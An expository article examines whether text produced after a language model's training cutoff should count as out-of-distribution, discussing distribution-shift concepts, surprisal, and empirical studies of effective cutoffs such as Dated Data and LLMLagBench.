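# When text produced after a training cutoff counts as out-of-distribution

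## What a cutoff date and a training distribution are

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking one token after another. Developers train the model by running it over a very large collection of existing text and adjusting its internal numbers so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. After training stops, people use the model on text written later, often about later events.

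Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the model's training data, and they expect the model to do worse on it. The date rule applies this label to everything produced after the training data end. The rule is simple to apply, but whether it is right depends on some ideas that people tend to blur in everyday talk about cutoffs.

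### The collection and its date

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, which makes them a convenient example. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven parts in the main collection for OLMo 2: web pages, two sets of academic papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, encyclopedia pages, and general program code. For the web pages, the developers kept only the tenth of a cleaned crawl that an automatic classifier ranked highest for quality. The version with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) trained on 4 trillion tokens, or one pass over the collection. The version with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion, or one and a half passes, so its extra training repeated the same text and added nothing newer.

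This first stage, pre-training, uses most of the data, and smaller stages follow with their own datasets. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, 150 billion in a middle stage, and 45 billion in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes the same broad sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with steps that remove duplicates and filter the data.

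A cutoff date is the date at which the collection of training text ends. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) gives December 2023 for OLMo 2 1B, which was released in 2025, so about a year of newer text already existed at its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. Some developers publish two dates. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists a "training data cutoff" of August 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of May 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines the second as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Both dates for that model are June 2026.

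A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of the training data. For Opus 4.5, that date is August 2025. Text produced after the stated cutoff is post-cutoff. A model's effective cutoff for a given source is the date through which its answers reflect that source, and *Dated Data* (2024) found that it can be far from the stated cutoff.

### Sample and distribution

Training data are a sample, just as a thousand voters interviewed by a pollster are a sample of the electorate. The training distribution is the probability distribution that the data are assumed to come from. It assigns a probability to every text that the same process of writing, collecting and filtering could have produced, including the many that it did not produce.

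Treating training text as a random sample from a distribution is partly a simplification, since nobody picked the web's pages at random. Even when developers do sample, they choose the proportions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle stage of training on 100 billion tokens, sampled from a pool of 2.19 trillion in a mix that its developers tuned to strengthen particular skills. In Dolma, a three-trillion-token collection, web pages from the Common Crawl archive make up 85.3 percent, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Halving that share would change the training distribution without changing the cutoff date.

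The fiction is useful because people want a model to work on examples it hasn't seen. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, a program that memorized every training example could score perfectly on those examples and still be useless on a new one. So researchers keep some examples out of training and test on them. If these held-out examples are new to the model and come from the same distribution as the rest, the error rate on them estimates the error rate on the whole population. With *n* examples, the standard deviation of that estimate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For 10,000 examples that is 0.005, enough to place the true error rate within one percentage point about 95 percent of the time.

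A collection of text is out-of-distribution if it comes from a distribution that differs from the comparison distribution. A single input is out-of-distribution if it is improbable or atypical under the comparison distribution. For example, if customers of a bank's chat assistant have only ever asked about cards and loans, a question about visa rules is out-of-distribution relative to their past questions. The training distribution is the obvious choice for comparison, but others are possible, and the choice can change whether a text counts as out-of-distribution.

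Researchers have not settled on one meaning of "out-of-distribution" (OOD). Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that the term is used ambiguously, criticize the standard definition as a bare difference in distribution, and separate four kinds of OOD data. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, concentrate on inputs that belong to a class absent from training, such as the visa question. This approach suits a classifier but fits a language model badly, because a model that predicts the next token always chooses from the same fixed vocabulary. No new class appears, so on a literal reading no post-cutoff text could count as OOD. Lang and colleagues do mention cutoff dates, but they make a much weaker claim than the date rule does, namely that new tasks may appear after the cutoff and so detection still matters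 for large models.

### Was it in the data, and is it the same kind of thing?

Whether an input, or a near copy of it, was in the training data is easy to confuse with whether the input is in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same source as the training data or at least looks typical of it. Any combination of answers is possible.

| | Typical of the training distribution | Atypical of it |
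|---|---|---|
| **In the training data** | A football report that the crawler collected | A page of garbled characters that the crawler picked up once by accident |
| **Not in the training data** | A football report from the same season, held out for testing | A log file in a format that no training document resembles |

Every ordinary held-out test set belongs in the lower left cell. If newness alone made an item out-of-distribution, no such test could measure how well a model handles new items from its training distribution.

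Whether a text was in the training data is easy to confuse with whether it is typical of that data. Lang and colleagues' survey first describes OOD samples as ones "not seen in the training phase", which taken alone would cover almost every sentence anyone writes, though its formal definition concerns distributions. In practice, the two questions have separate tools. Membership inference, the subject of *OLMo-Detect*, tries to establish whether a particular text was in the data. *Olmo 3* also addresses exposure, with a decontamination step meant to keep test questions out of the training mix. Neither method shows whether a text is typical.

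Removing the exact items can leave very similar ones behind. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* notes that SmolTalk2, a post-training collection, includes synthetic questions derived from the training split of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A problem from the test split could be absent from that collection and still be about as in-distribution as possible.

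### Three inputs from after the cutoff

Three invented examples will be useful throughout. Assume that somebody wrote each of them six months after a model's stated cutoff.

- **The football report.** Eastmere Town beat Norbridge 2–1 with a late goal from a substitute. The score is new and so is the substitute's name. The form is that of thousands of earlier reports.
- **The mayor question.** "Who is the mayor of Eastmere?" People asked this in the same words before the cutoff. The town has since elected someone else.
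- **The method paper.** A computer-science paper introduces a new way of training models, gives it a name nobody had used, defines it in equations, and reports that it beats two older methods. Most of its sentences would pass unnoticed in a paper from the year before. The definition would not.

The date rule puts all three in the same class, but they differ in what has changed. The standard vocabulary for distribution shift describes some of those differences well.

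That vocabulary splits a task into an input *x* and the right answer *y*. The joint distribution is $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, where $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $P(y \mid x)$ is how probable each answer is for that input. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes covariate shift as the case where training and test data share $P(y \mid x)$ but differ in $P(x)$. For example, covariate shift occurs if readers start asking a model to summarize twice as many football reports as before, while a good summary of any given report stays the same.

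Concept shift is a change in the second factor, the right answer to the same input. *Dive into Deep Learning* offers job titles, whose meanings move over the years, and the mayor question is as clean a case as one could want. It is also a nasty one. The textbook imagines a world in which every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same; nobody could discover the swap by looking at the pictures. Nor could any test on the wording of the mayor question reveal that its answer has changed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside anything the system learned from. (Much depends on what counts as the input. Put the date into the question and the old answer is still right for the old date, so what has changed is which questions people ask.)

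The method paper fits the definition of concept shift less well, because the question of how fast the new method runs has no earlier right answer for the present one to differ from. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves more generally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when one distribution gives some inputs zero probability.

Drift is change over time in the text people produce or in which answers are correct, and it can be slow. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of news, most of which stays the same from one month to the next while new stories appear.

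### Loss and surprisal

To measure any of this, researchers need a number for how well a model predicts a text. The basic one is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose a model receives the words "Eastmere Town won the" and gives the token "match" a probability of 1/8. If "match" does come next, its surprisal is

$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{8} = 3 \text{ bits.}$$

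A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0. Surprisals add up along a text, so three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 have a total surprisal of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits, or 2 bits per token on average. Models split text into tokens differently, so comparisons between them often use bits per byte. If those three tokens take up 12 bytes, the text averages 0.5 bits per byte.

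Loss is a score of how wrong a model's predictions are, and training lowers it. For a language model, loss is normally the average surprisal per token, which is 2 bits in the example just given. Many papers use natural logarithms and report loss in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Even a model that predicted every next token with its true probability would have some loss on average, and a model reaches this minimum only if its probabilities match the true ones. The minimum varies between texts, since a league table is easier to predict than a poem. Higher loss on newer writing could therefore mean that the model fits it worse, or only that the writing is inherently less predictable.

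### What depends on the verdict

First, the distinction affects how far a user should trust an answer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that the company's models may lack accurate information about events after their cutoffs. That warning applies to the mayor question, but it has little bearing on a request to shorten the football report, because the report contains every fact the model needs. A user who treated both requests as equally risky would either trust the answer about the mayor too much or distrust the shortened report too much.

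A model can score lower on a test written after its cutoff for several reasons. If it gets 80 percent on an old exam and 65 percent on a new one, the new exam may come from a different distribution. Or the old exam and its answers may have been in the training data, in which case the 80 percent overstated the model's ability and the lower score is more accurate. The new exam may also just be harder. Only the first explanation makes the new questions out-of-distribution, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it is the right one.

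The kind of change also affects how much retraining is needed, which matters because retraining costs money. Under covariate shift, the old answers are still right, so developers can reuse the old examples, weighting each by $p(x)/q(x)$, its probability in current use divided by its probability in training. An input that has become twice as common counts double. This method fails where $q(x)$ is zero, because there are no examples to reweight. Under concept shift, developers need new answers. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends collecting new labels and training from scratch when the change is extreme, and running a few more training steps on new data when the change is slow, which it describes as the usual case. A cheaper option for a language model is to supply the current document or a search tool along with the question, which may be enough for the question about the mayor.

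## Which distribution new text is compared with

Changing the comparison distribution can change whether the same data counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), as happened in image recognition. ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with blur and other distortions, dates from when researchers trained their models on the ImageNet collection. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that most of these distortions are no longer OOD for models trained on images from the web, because the web already contains blurred and badly compressed pictures.

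Text written after a language model's cutoff can be compared with at least four distributions. The table shows whether the football report, the mayor question and the method paper count as out-of-distribution under each one.

| Comparison distribution | Football report | Mayor question | Method paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finite training set | Out | In, if the crawler had picked it up | Out |
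| The process that produced text up to the cutoff | In | In, though the right answer has changed | Mostly in, but the definition is atypical |
| The longer process of people writing | In | In | In |
| One task, such as shortening match reports | In | Out | Out |

### Four comparisons

A training set of *n* different texts is a distribution in which each of those texts has probability 1/*n* and every other text has probability zero. Under this comparison, the football report is out-of-distribution because nobody had written that exact report before. Every held-out report from an earlier season is also out-of-distribution, so this comparison does not separate texts by whether they were written before or after the cutoff. The mayor question can be in-distribution, even though it is the input of the three that the model is most likely to get wrong. This comparison tracks whether a text was in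 the training set, which is hard to establish. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes training collections as difficult to audit, and notes that a model may predict an unseen text well because the text resembles familiar phrases and structures.

The process that produced text up to the cutoff is the training distribution in the usual sense. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for change over time, write such a distribution as a mixture of periods:

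$$P^{tr} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t P_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the distribution of inputs and answers in period *t*, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the training data from that period, which is zero after the cutoff. The football report is in-distribution because earlier periods produced thousands like it. The method paper is harder to classify because only its definition is atypical. Whether the whole paper counts as out-of-distribution depends on the threshold, which the formula doesn't specify. The shares also affect what counts as typical. If nearly all of a collection dates from the last ten years, a letter from 1850 can be less typical than a football report from next month.

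One can also treat everything people write as the output of one long process, and later text as a further draw from it. All three inputs are then in-distribution, because researchers have always given new methods new names and towns have always replaced their mayors. *Contextures* (2025) comes close to this view, though its claim is an argument rather than a measurement. It argues that for models of this kind researchers need only study changes in the shares of groups already present, since the training set is so large that a test sample is very unlikely to be missing from it. Taken literally, that can't be right, because an ordinary held-out text is missing from the training set. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) assumes, also without measuring it, that a large pre-trained model estimates the distribution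 of all human language.

Knowing that new text comes from "the same process" as the training text tells a user very little about when to distrust a model. Thermometer readings taken in one town from January to July all come from the same weather, yet the July reading may be higher than any before it. The process gives the next reading the distribution $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, which can differ a lot from the average of the past. Nobody can estimate the whole process from a single history with the future missing. Anything a person writes is also by definition a draw from human writing, so this comparison would count almost no text as out-of-distribution.

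A company with one application can compare new inputs with the inputs that the application is for. If it shortens match reports, the football report is in, the other two inputs are out, and so is a poem from 1900. At the town's information desk, the mayor question would be the most ordinary input of the day. Zhang and colleagues use a comparison of this kind. They take a model that somebody has fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow collection), treat that collection as in-distribution, and use the original model as a stand-in for everything else. Their score is

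$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

and a high score marks a text as foreign to the task. One of their examples is the question whether there are nuclear power plants in the US, which they put to a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The model replied with needless arithmetic about what percentage of the states had one. The date of the question is irrelevant here. But a task comparison can't warn the information desk that the model may still name the old mayor.

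### When the date is part of the input

There is a short proof that all post-cutoff text is out-of-distribution. Record each item as a pair (*x*, *d*), where *x* is the text and *d* is the date on which somebody produced it, and let *c* be the cutoff. The training distribution gives no probability to dates after *c*. A pair can't be more probable than its date alone, so

$$P_{tr}(x, d) \le P_{tr}(d) = 0 \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } d > c.$$

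Every post-cutoff pair has probability zero, whatever the text.

The proof is valid, but it never uses *x*, so it would apply even to a new text that matched a training document word for word. It would also apply to other gaps in the dates the training data covers. If the developers had held out everything from one Tuesday in 2019, that Tuesday's text would have probability zero, although hardly anyone could tell it from Monday's.

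A language model normally receives the words without a record of when somebody wrote them. So the more relevant distributions are those of the text alone, with the date summed out:

$$P_{old}(x) = \sum_{d \le c} P(d \mid d \le c)\,P(x \mid d), \qquad P_{new}(x) = \sum_{d > c} P(d \mid d > c)\,P(x \mid d).$$

Suppose there are only two possible texts. Before the cutoff, 60 percent of items are text A and 40 percent are text B; afterwards the split is 50–50. If each item includes its date, the old and new distributions don't overlap, but if dates are left out, they share min(0.6, 0.5) + min(0.4, 0.5) = 0.9 of their probability. A numerical distance can measure the remaining difference, but text A is only 1.2 times as probable under the old distribution as under the new one. Yao and colleagues explicitly allow for the distribution to stay the same between neighbouring periods, so that $P_t =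 P_{t-1}$.

Some texts state their own date. If the football report opens with the date of the match, the date is part of *x*, and summing out *d* does not remove it. The proof still doesn't fully apply, because older documents often mention future dates, in fixture lists, loan agreements and science fiction, so the date string need not have probability zero. It may be surprising, but the surprise is confined to the date. If a report has 400 tokens that average 2 bits each, and the new date takes 15 bits more than a familiar one would, the date adds less than 2 percent to the total of 800 bits. Anyone can also delete the date and look at the rest.

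Other clues are harder to delete, such as the name of a new president or a product that didn't exist before. If every later text contained an unmistakable clue like these, old and new text would not overlap at all, even with the date summed out. The overlap depends on later texts that somebody could just as well have written earlier. There are plainly many of these, but finding out how many requires examining the texts themselves, not just their dates.

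Even a true probability of zero doesn't determine how well a model will perform. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes experiments with GPT-2, an early language-model design, on prompts made of numbers from cosine curves. When the training prompts came from multiples of a single curve, the error grew as the test curves moved away from it. In another setting, the error was negligible even for curves with zero density under the training distribution. The suggested reason is that those curves were combinations of curves the model had trained on. This toy problem is far from news or research papers, but it shows that a model doesn't necessarily fail on inputs with zero probability under its training distribution.

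### The date rule in use

Researchers were splitting data by date before chatbots became popular. In one experiment, *WILDS* (2020) labels 20,000 Yelp reviews from 2014 to 2019 as OOD for models trained on earlier reviews. BERT, an older language model, classified 76.0 percent of them correctly on average, and the largest gap between it and a comparable model trained on the later reviews was 3.1 points. Yao and colleagues also count everything after a split date as OOD, and report an average performance drop of 20 percent. But they included only datasets with a substantial drop, so their figure doesn't estimate the usual effect of time. In both projects the researchers trained the models themselves and knew what was in the data. They labeled the test set as OOD by its date, then measured whether performance was worse on it.

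Researchers did not know exactly what ChatGPT had been trained on, though its data reportedly ran to 2021. To test it on OOD data, Wang, Hu and colleagues used two datasets released in 2022 in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (February 2023), one of product reviews from the shop Flipkart and one of medical diagnosis cases. They conceded that ChatGPT might have trained on similar material, but expected a shift anyway because time had passed. They also suggested "out-of-example" as a more careful name for the datasets, on the grounds that the items themselves had not appeared in ChatGPT's training data. However, a dataset released in 2022 can contain reviews posted earlier, so some items may have been in the training data.

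*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad set of trustworthiness tests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, explicitly defines OOD by date. It treats knowledge in the training data, from before a specific time, as in-distribution and knowledge from after that time as OOD. Its multiple-choice news questions came from RealtimeQA, a collection based on outlets such as CNN and USA Today. All 855 questions from 2020 counted as in-distribution. The 263 from January 6 to March 10, 2023 counted as OOD because GPT-4 generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021. The researchers recorded refusals separately because a good model was supposed to answer the old questions and refuse the ones it couldn't know about.

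| Percent | GPT-3.5, 2020 questions | GPT-3.5, 2023 questions | GPT-4, 2020 questions | GPT-4, 2023 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 73.5 | 44.5 | 77.4 | 20.2 |
| Refused | 15.9 | 35.7 | 14.7 | 72.6 |
| Correct, out of those not refused | 87.3 | 69.2 | 90.8 | 73.6 |

Both models are now several generations old, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4's overall accuracy fell by 57 points, but most of the fall came from refusals, which the researchers wanted. The percentages work out to 191 refusals on the 263 later questions and 53 correct answers to the other 72. Random guessing among four options would have got about 18 right. The 72 were presumably the easier questions, so this result doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done on all 263. Still, *DecodingTrust* reports that the models could readily infer some of the answers, so a question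 about a later event can sometimes be answered from earlier knowledge.

The same benchmark has a separate test of OOD style, which is defined by how common a style is in the training data rather than by date, as OOD knowledge is. Sentences in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible count as OOD because sources for them are limited and far from modern usage, while tweets count as less OOD because they are common on the internet. GPT-4 correctly judged the sentiment of 94.4 percent of the original sentences and 83.1 percent of the more heavily altered biblical versions.

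Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, describe the date as a workaround, in which researchers collect data made public after a certain time because developers usually disclose when their training data end. They warn that such benchmarks may soon go out of date as models improve, and they used the style test instead.

### Is the term ill-defined for web-scale models?

Researchers use this workaround because many of them doubt that anyone can directly separate in-distribution text from out-of-distribution (OOD) text. In *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) call it "generally very difficult, if not impossible" to define OOD instances for a large language model, though more feasible for a specific application. The literature gives several reasons for this difficulty, some stronger than others.

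Secrecy about training data limits what outsiders can check, but it doesn't change the definition of out-of-distribution. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports that many providers no longer disclose their training data in detail, and cites OpenAI's description of GPT-4's data as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) says that without control over how test data relate to training data, it is hard to tell whether a model's impressive examples reflect real generalization. Its labels for studies that don't fit the main types include "assumed shift". The problem is smaller when the training data are open. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) calls true out-of-distribution datasets hard to define for large models, but it also describes a small model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on machine-written stories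 that should contain no typos, so stories with typos are out-of-distribution for that model.

Dong and colleagues also cite the size of the training collections, which makes it hard to say precisely what developers have *not* used. Here they conflate exposure with typicality, since a text can be in a very large collection and still be atypical of it.

A more serious objection is that the models are open-ended. Song and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no clear boundaries between tasks, which makes the usual notion of a shift harder to apply. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, find the same problem in models that handle images and text together. They call the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution "ill-defined" because concepts in an open world are continuous and cannot all be listed. Any definition that relies on classes absent from training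 therefore fails, but two distributions of text can still be compared if both are named. Farquhar and Gal ask for something similar, and provide a template for researchers to describe the scope of the shift they have studied.

Several newer works offer definitions of their own. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each stage of training. An input *x* is out for stage *k* if it is unlikely under that stage's data distribution $\mathcal{D}^{(k)}$, for example if

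$$p_{\mathcal{D}^{(k)}}(x) < \tau_k$$

for some threshold $\tau_k$. It is out for the model as a whole if it is out for a stage that matters to the task. A coding request in an odd format can be in for pre-training and out for the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, and the resulting failure is then one of following instructions, with no gap in knowledge behind it. They also grade each distribution by how much of it outsiders can observe, from a representative sample down to nothing.

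This is more precise than the date rule, but two problems remain. First, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) stresses that low probability is an unreliable sign that text is out-of-distribution. A collection that repeated one ordinary sentence a thousand times would clearly come from another source, yet every item would pass the threshold. Second, the threshold misses the mayor question, which is probable at every stage. Wang, Liu and their colleagues treat facts from after pre-training as a case that no adjustment of the model can handle without outside information. That is a sound point about missing information, but it doesn't make the question improbable.

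Lin and colleagues define an OOD instance by whether training has covered its meaning well enough. They count an object in an image as OOD if it is marginal to the scene or appears in an unusual form, even if the object is common. They use existing models' matching scores to help find such cases. This makes the definition usable, but some of the poor performance on their benchmark may result from selecting cases this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) widens the comparison differently, by treating a language model benchmark as defining a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Under this definition, adding an "I don't know" option to the 2023 news questions changed the distribution, even though the events stayed the same. With that option, GPT-4's refusals rose from 73 to 89 percent.

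None of these proposals makes the date alone the criterion.

### The case for the date rule, and its cost

The date rule is especially useful for closed models, because anyone can check when a document appeared without seeing the training data. Two researchers who apply the rule to the same document will also agree. For someone designing an exam, the rule may be enough, because a model can't have memorized the answer to a question written after its cutoff, provided that the cutoff date the developer gives is right and the question isn't a near copy of an older one.

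But these advantages concern exposure, while the label is supposed to describe the input. If two people write the same sentence, one on the last day of data collection and the other the next morning, the date rule counts only the first copy as in-distribution. The rule also ignores how unusual a text is, so a strange old text counts as in-distribution while a routine new one does not. Nor can the label explain why a model scores lower on newer questions, because under this rule calling them out-of-distribution only repeats that they are newer.

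## How sharp the cutoff is in the training data

The date rule relies on the stated cutoff, which is a poor boundary in practice. Training data covers some periods before the cutoff less well than others and includes some material from after it, because developers combine many sources, each with its own last date, and people keep writing about a month long after it is over.

### Why the edge is blurred

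A model's training sources can end years apart. According to *Dated Data*, the developers of LLaMA, a model family from Meta, used a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 but no web crawl later than 2020. The model could learn about a 2021 event from Wikipedia but not from the crawled web pages, so no single cutoff date is right for both sources.

The last months before a cutoff are also thinly covered. Suppose an election leads to 100 web pages in its first month and 20 more in each month of the following four years, as people write retrospectives and biographies. A collection that ends one month after the election would hold about 9 percent of the eventual 1,060 pages. The evidence for such a lag on the real web is indirect. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in OLMo 2's pre-training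 data, which runs to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. The most recent years were clearly not the best covered, though a lag in writing alone can hardly explain a gap of more than a decade.

Web crawls also add old text, because a crawler downloads whatever is online that day, including pages that nobody has changed for years. The date of a crawl is therefore only the latest date its pages could have been written.

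Later training can instead extend a model's knowledge past its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may refer only to pre-training, after which developers train the model on user preferences they collected later. Newer facts can also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. They cite a report that the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024.

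The dates on documents can be wrong too. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) built a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 to train models of that period. A check of the scans' origins found 40 suspect documents, none of which the archive's date field had flagged. After filtering, later text from one of the two sources still made up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the corpus. Research papers often have different online and official publication dates, so *ScienceMeter* (2025), a dataset of papers from ten fields, leaves a gap around each model's cutoff. For a cutoff of December 2023, its "prior" papers end in September 2023 and its "new" ones begin in March 2024.

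### Which version of Wikipedia a model fits best

*Dated Data* estimates effective cutoffs using old versions of Wikipedia articles. The paper uses about 5,000 of the most edited articles, with one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Because the topics are the same in every month, differences in how well a model predicts the text come from the edits. If a town's article was updated with a new mayor in May 2021, a model trained mostly on older copies should predict the April version better than the May version.

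They measured predictability as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. An average of 2 bits per token gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
2. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of values, since an article occasionally turns into an empty redirect for a month, and average the rest. Call the result $\bar{p}(m)$.
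3. Rescale the averages so that the best month gets 0 and the worst gets 1:

$$\text{relative perplexity}(m) = \frac{\bar{p}(m) - \min \bar{p}}{\max \bar{p} - \min \bar{p}}$$

4. Take the month with relative perplexity 0 as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Rescaling makes the curves of different models comparable, but it also hides how much the fit varies. After rescaling, a curve that runs from 10.0 to 10.1 looks the same as one that runs from 10 to 20.

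Three older models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, matched their documentation. They were trained on the Pile, a public collection with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and they best fitted Wikipedia versions from that month. Other models best fitted versions years older than their newest data. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted versions from the middle of 2019. FalconRW's developers used only web pages, with crawls up to February 2023, and removed everything from Wikipedia's own site. The data still contained Wikipedia articles, because other websites reproduce them, and the model best fitted versions from around January 2020. Model size made little difference. LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters all best fitted versions from the same date.

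To find the cause, the researchers searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data. For each article, they retrieved the ten closest documents, kept those that differed from some monthly version of the article by less than 20 percent of their characters, and assigned each to the month it matched best. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023. Recent crawls contained copies going back to 2016, and the developers' tools for removing duplicates had missed many of them. In C4, a cleaned crawl from April 2019, two documents remained that differed only in their spaces and line breaks.

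The Pile also allows a rough experiment, because it contains three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia snapshot. Pythia models trained on a deduplicated Pile, without the extra copies, no longer had a sharp minimum, and their best fit moved to an earlier date. Deduplication did not change when the sources ended, so the number of copies must have moved the estimate.

So the minimum marks the version a model fits best, which can be much older than the last version it trained on. RedPajama did train on the 2023 copy and may well answer some questions about 2022. Finding where a model's knowledge ends therefore requires a different test. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a short account of the study for general readers, describes the estimate as the point where perplexity starts to rise. That point coincides with the minimum when the curve has a sharp minimum, but FalconRW's curve stays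 low from late 2019 to early 2021, so the two could differ by about a year.

News may be less prone to the problem, since newspapers seldom rewrite an article month after month. The researchers also collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and used them to test models whose crawls ended in 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, as expected from the stated dates. The same stated cutoff can therefore be accurate for news but wrong by years for an encyclopedia.

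### Questions about dated events

Measuring perplexity requires the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models usually don't release. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) use only the model's answers in *LLMLagBench*. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They then hand-picked 1,713 questions, roughly seven per week, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They instruct each model to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second language model grades the answers from 0 to 2 by how closely they match the reference answer, and its grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

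The researchers then put the scores in date order and look for change points, dates at which the average score shifts. Their algorithm, PELT, splits the series into segments, adds up the squared distance of each score from its segment's average, and adds a penalty for every split. It chooses the segments with the lowest total. For example, the scores 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 have an average of 1 as one segment, and their squared distances from it add up to 6. Splitting them in the middle reduces the sum to 0, so PELT makes the split if the penalty is below 6. The researchers don't have to specify the number of change points in advance.

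Grok-4, a model from xAI, has a fairly sharp cutoff. Its average score was about 1.7 from the start of 2021 until late 2024. PELT placed change points at November 18, 2024 and January 1, 2025, and the share of refusals rose from 6.5 to 77 percent. This matches xAI's stated cutoff of November 2024. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it output a date in late 2023, about a year too early.

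Many other models had two change points far apart. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits the January 2025 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for the model. They suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of pre-training, with more limited updates later. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, they found only one change point, in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff they list.

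There is reason to doubt that training phases explain the change points. At least eleven of the tested models, from nine different developers, have their first change point on February 19 or 26, 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a phase of training in the same two weeks. The models may share a source of web text that becomes sparser around then, or the questions may get harder, which would make part of the drop a result of the test. PELT also fits flat segments, so it would represent even a steady decline as one or more steps. A second change point is therefore good evidence that performance was uneven before the stated cutoff, but weaker evidence of a second cutoff in the training data.

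Refusals also make the cutoff harder to locate, because a model may decline to answer a question it could answer. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023. It replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date of November 15. They can't confirm that the model had trained on later text, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Still, their example makes it risky to assume that the training data ends where refusals begin. Scores also don't fall to zero after the cutoff. One Polish model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff, which Pęzik and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses and grading errors.

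### A model built to stop at 1840

Outsiders have to infer what data commercial models were trained on, but Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, chose the data and then tested whether the cutoff was visible in the model. Lüshi-1840 has 983 million parameters and was trained on 12,262 Chinese books selected to predate 1840. Selecting them was hard because the open collections give no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus in effect ended in 1644, but twentieth-century text was scattered through it. Liu then had another language model re-date the books and filtered them again, though a final audit still found some later material.

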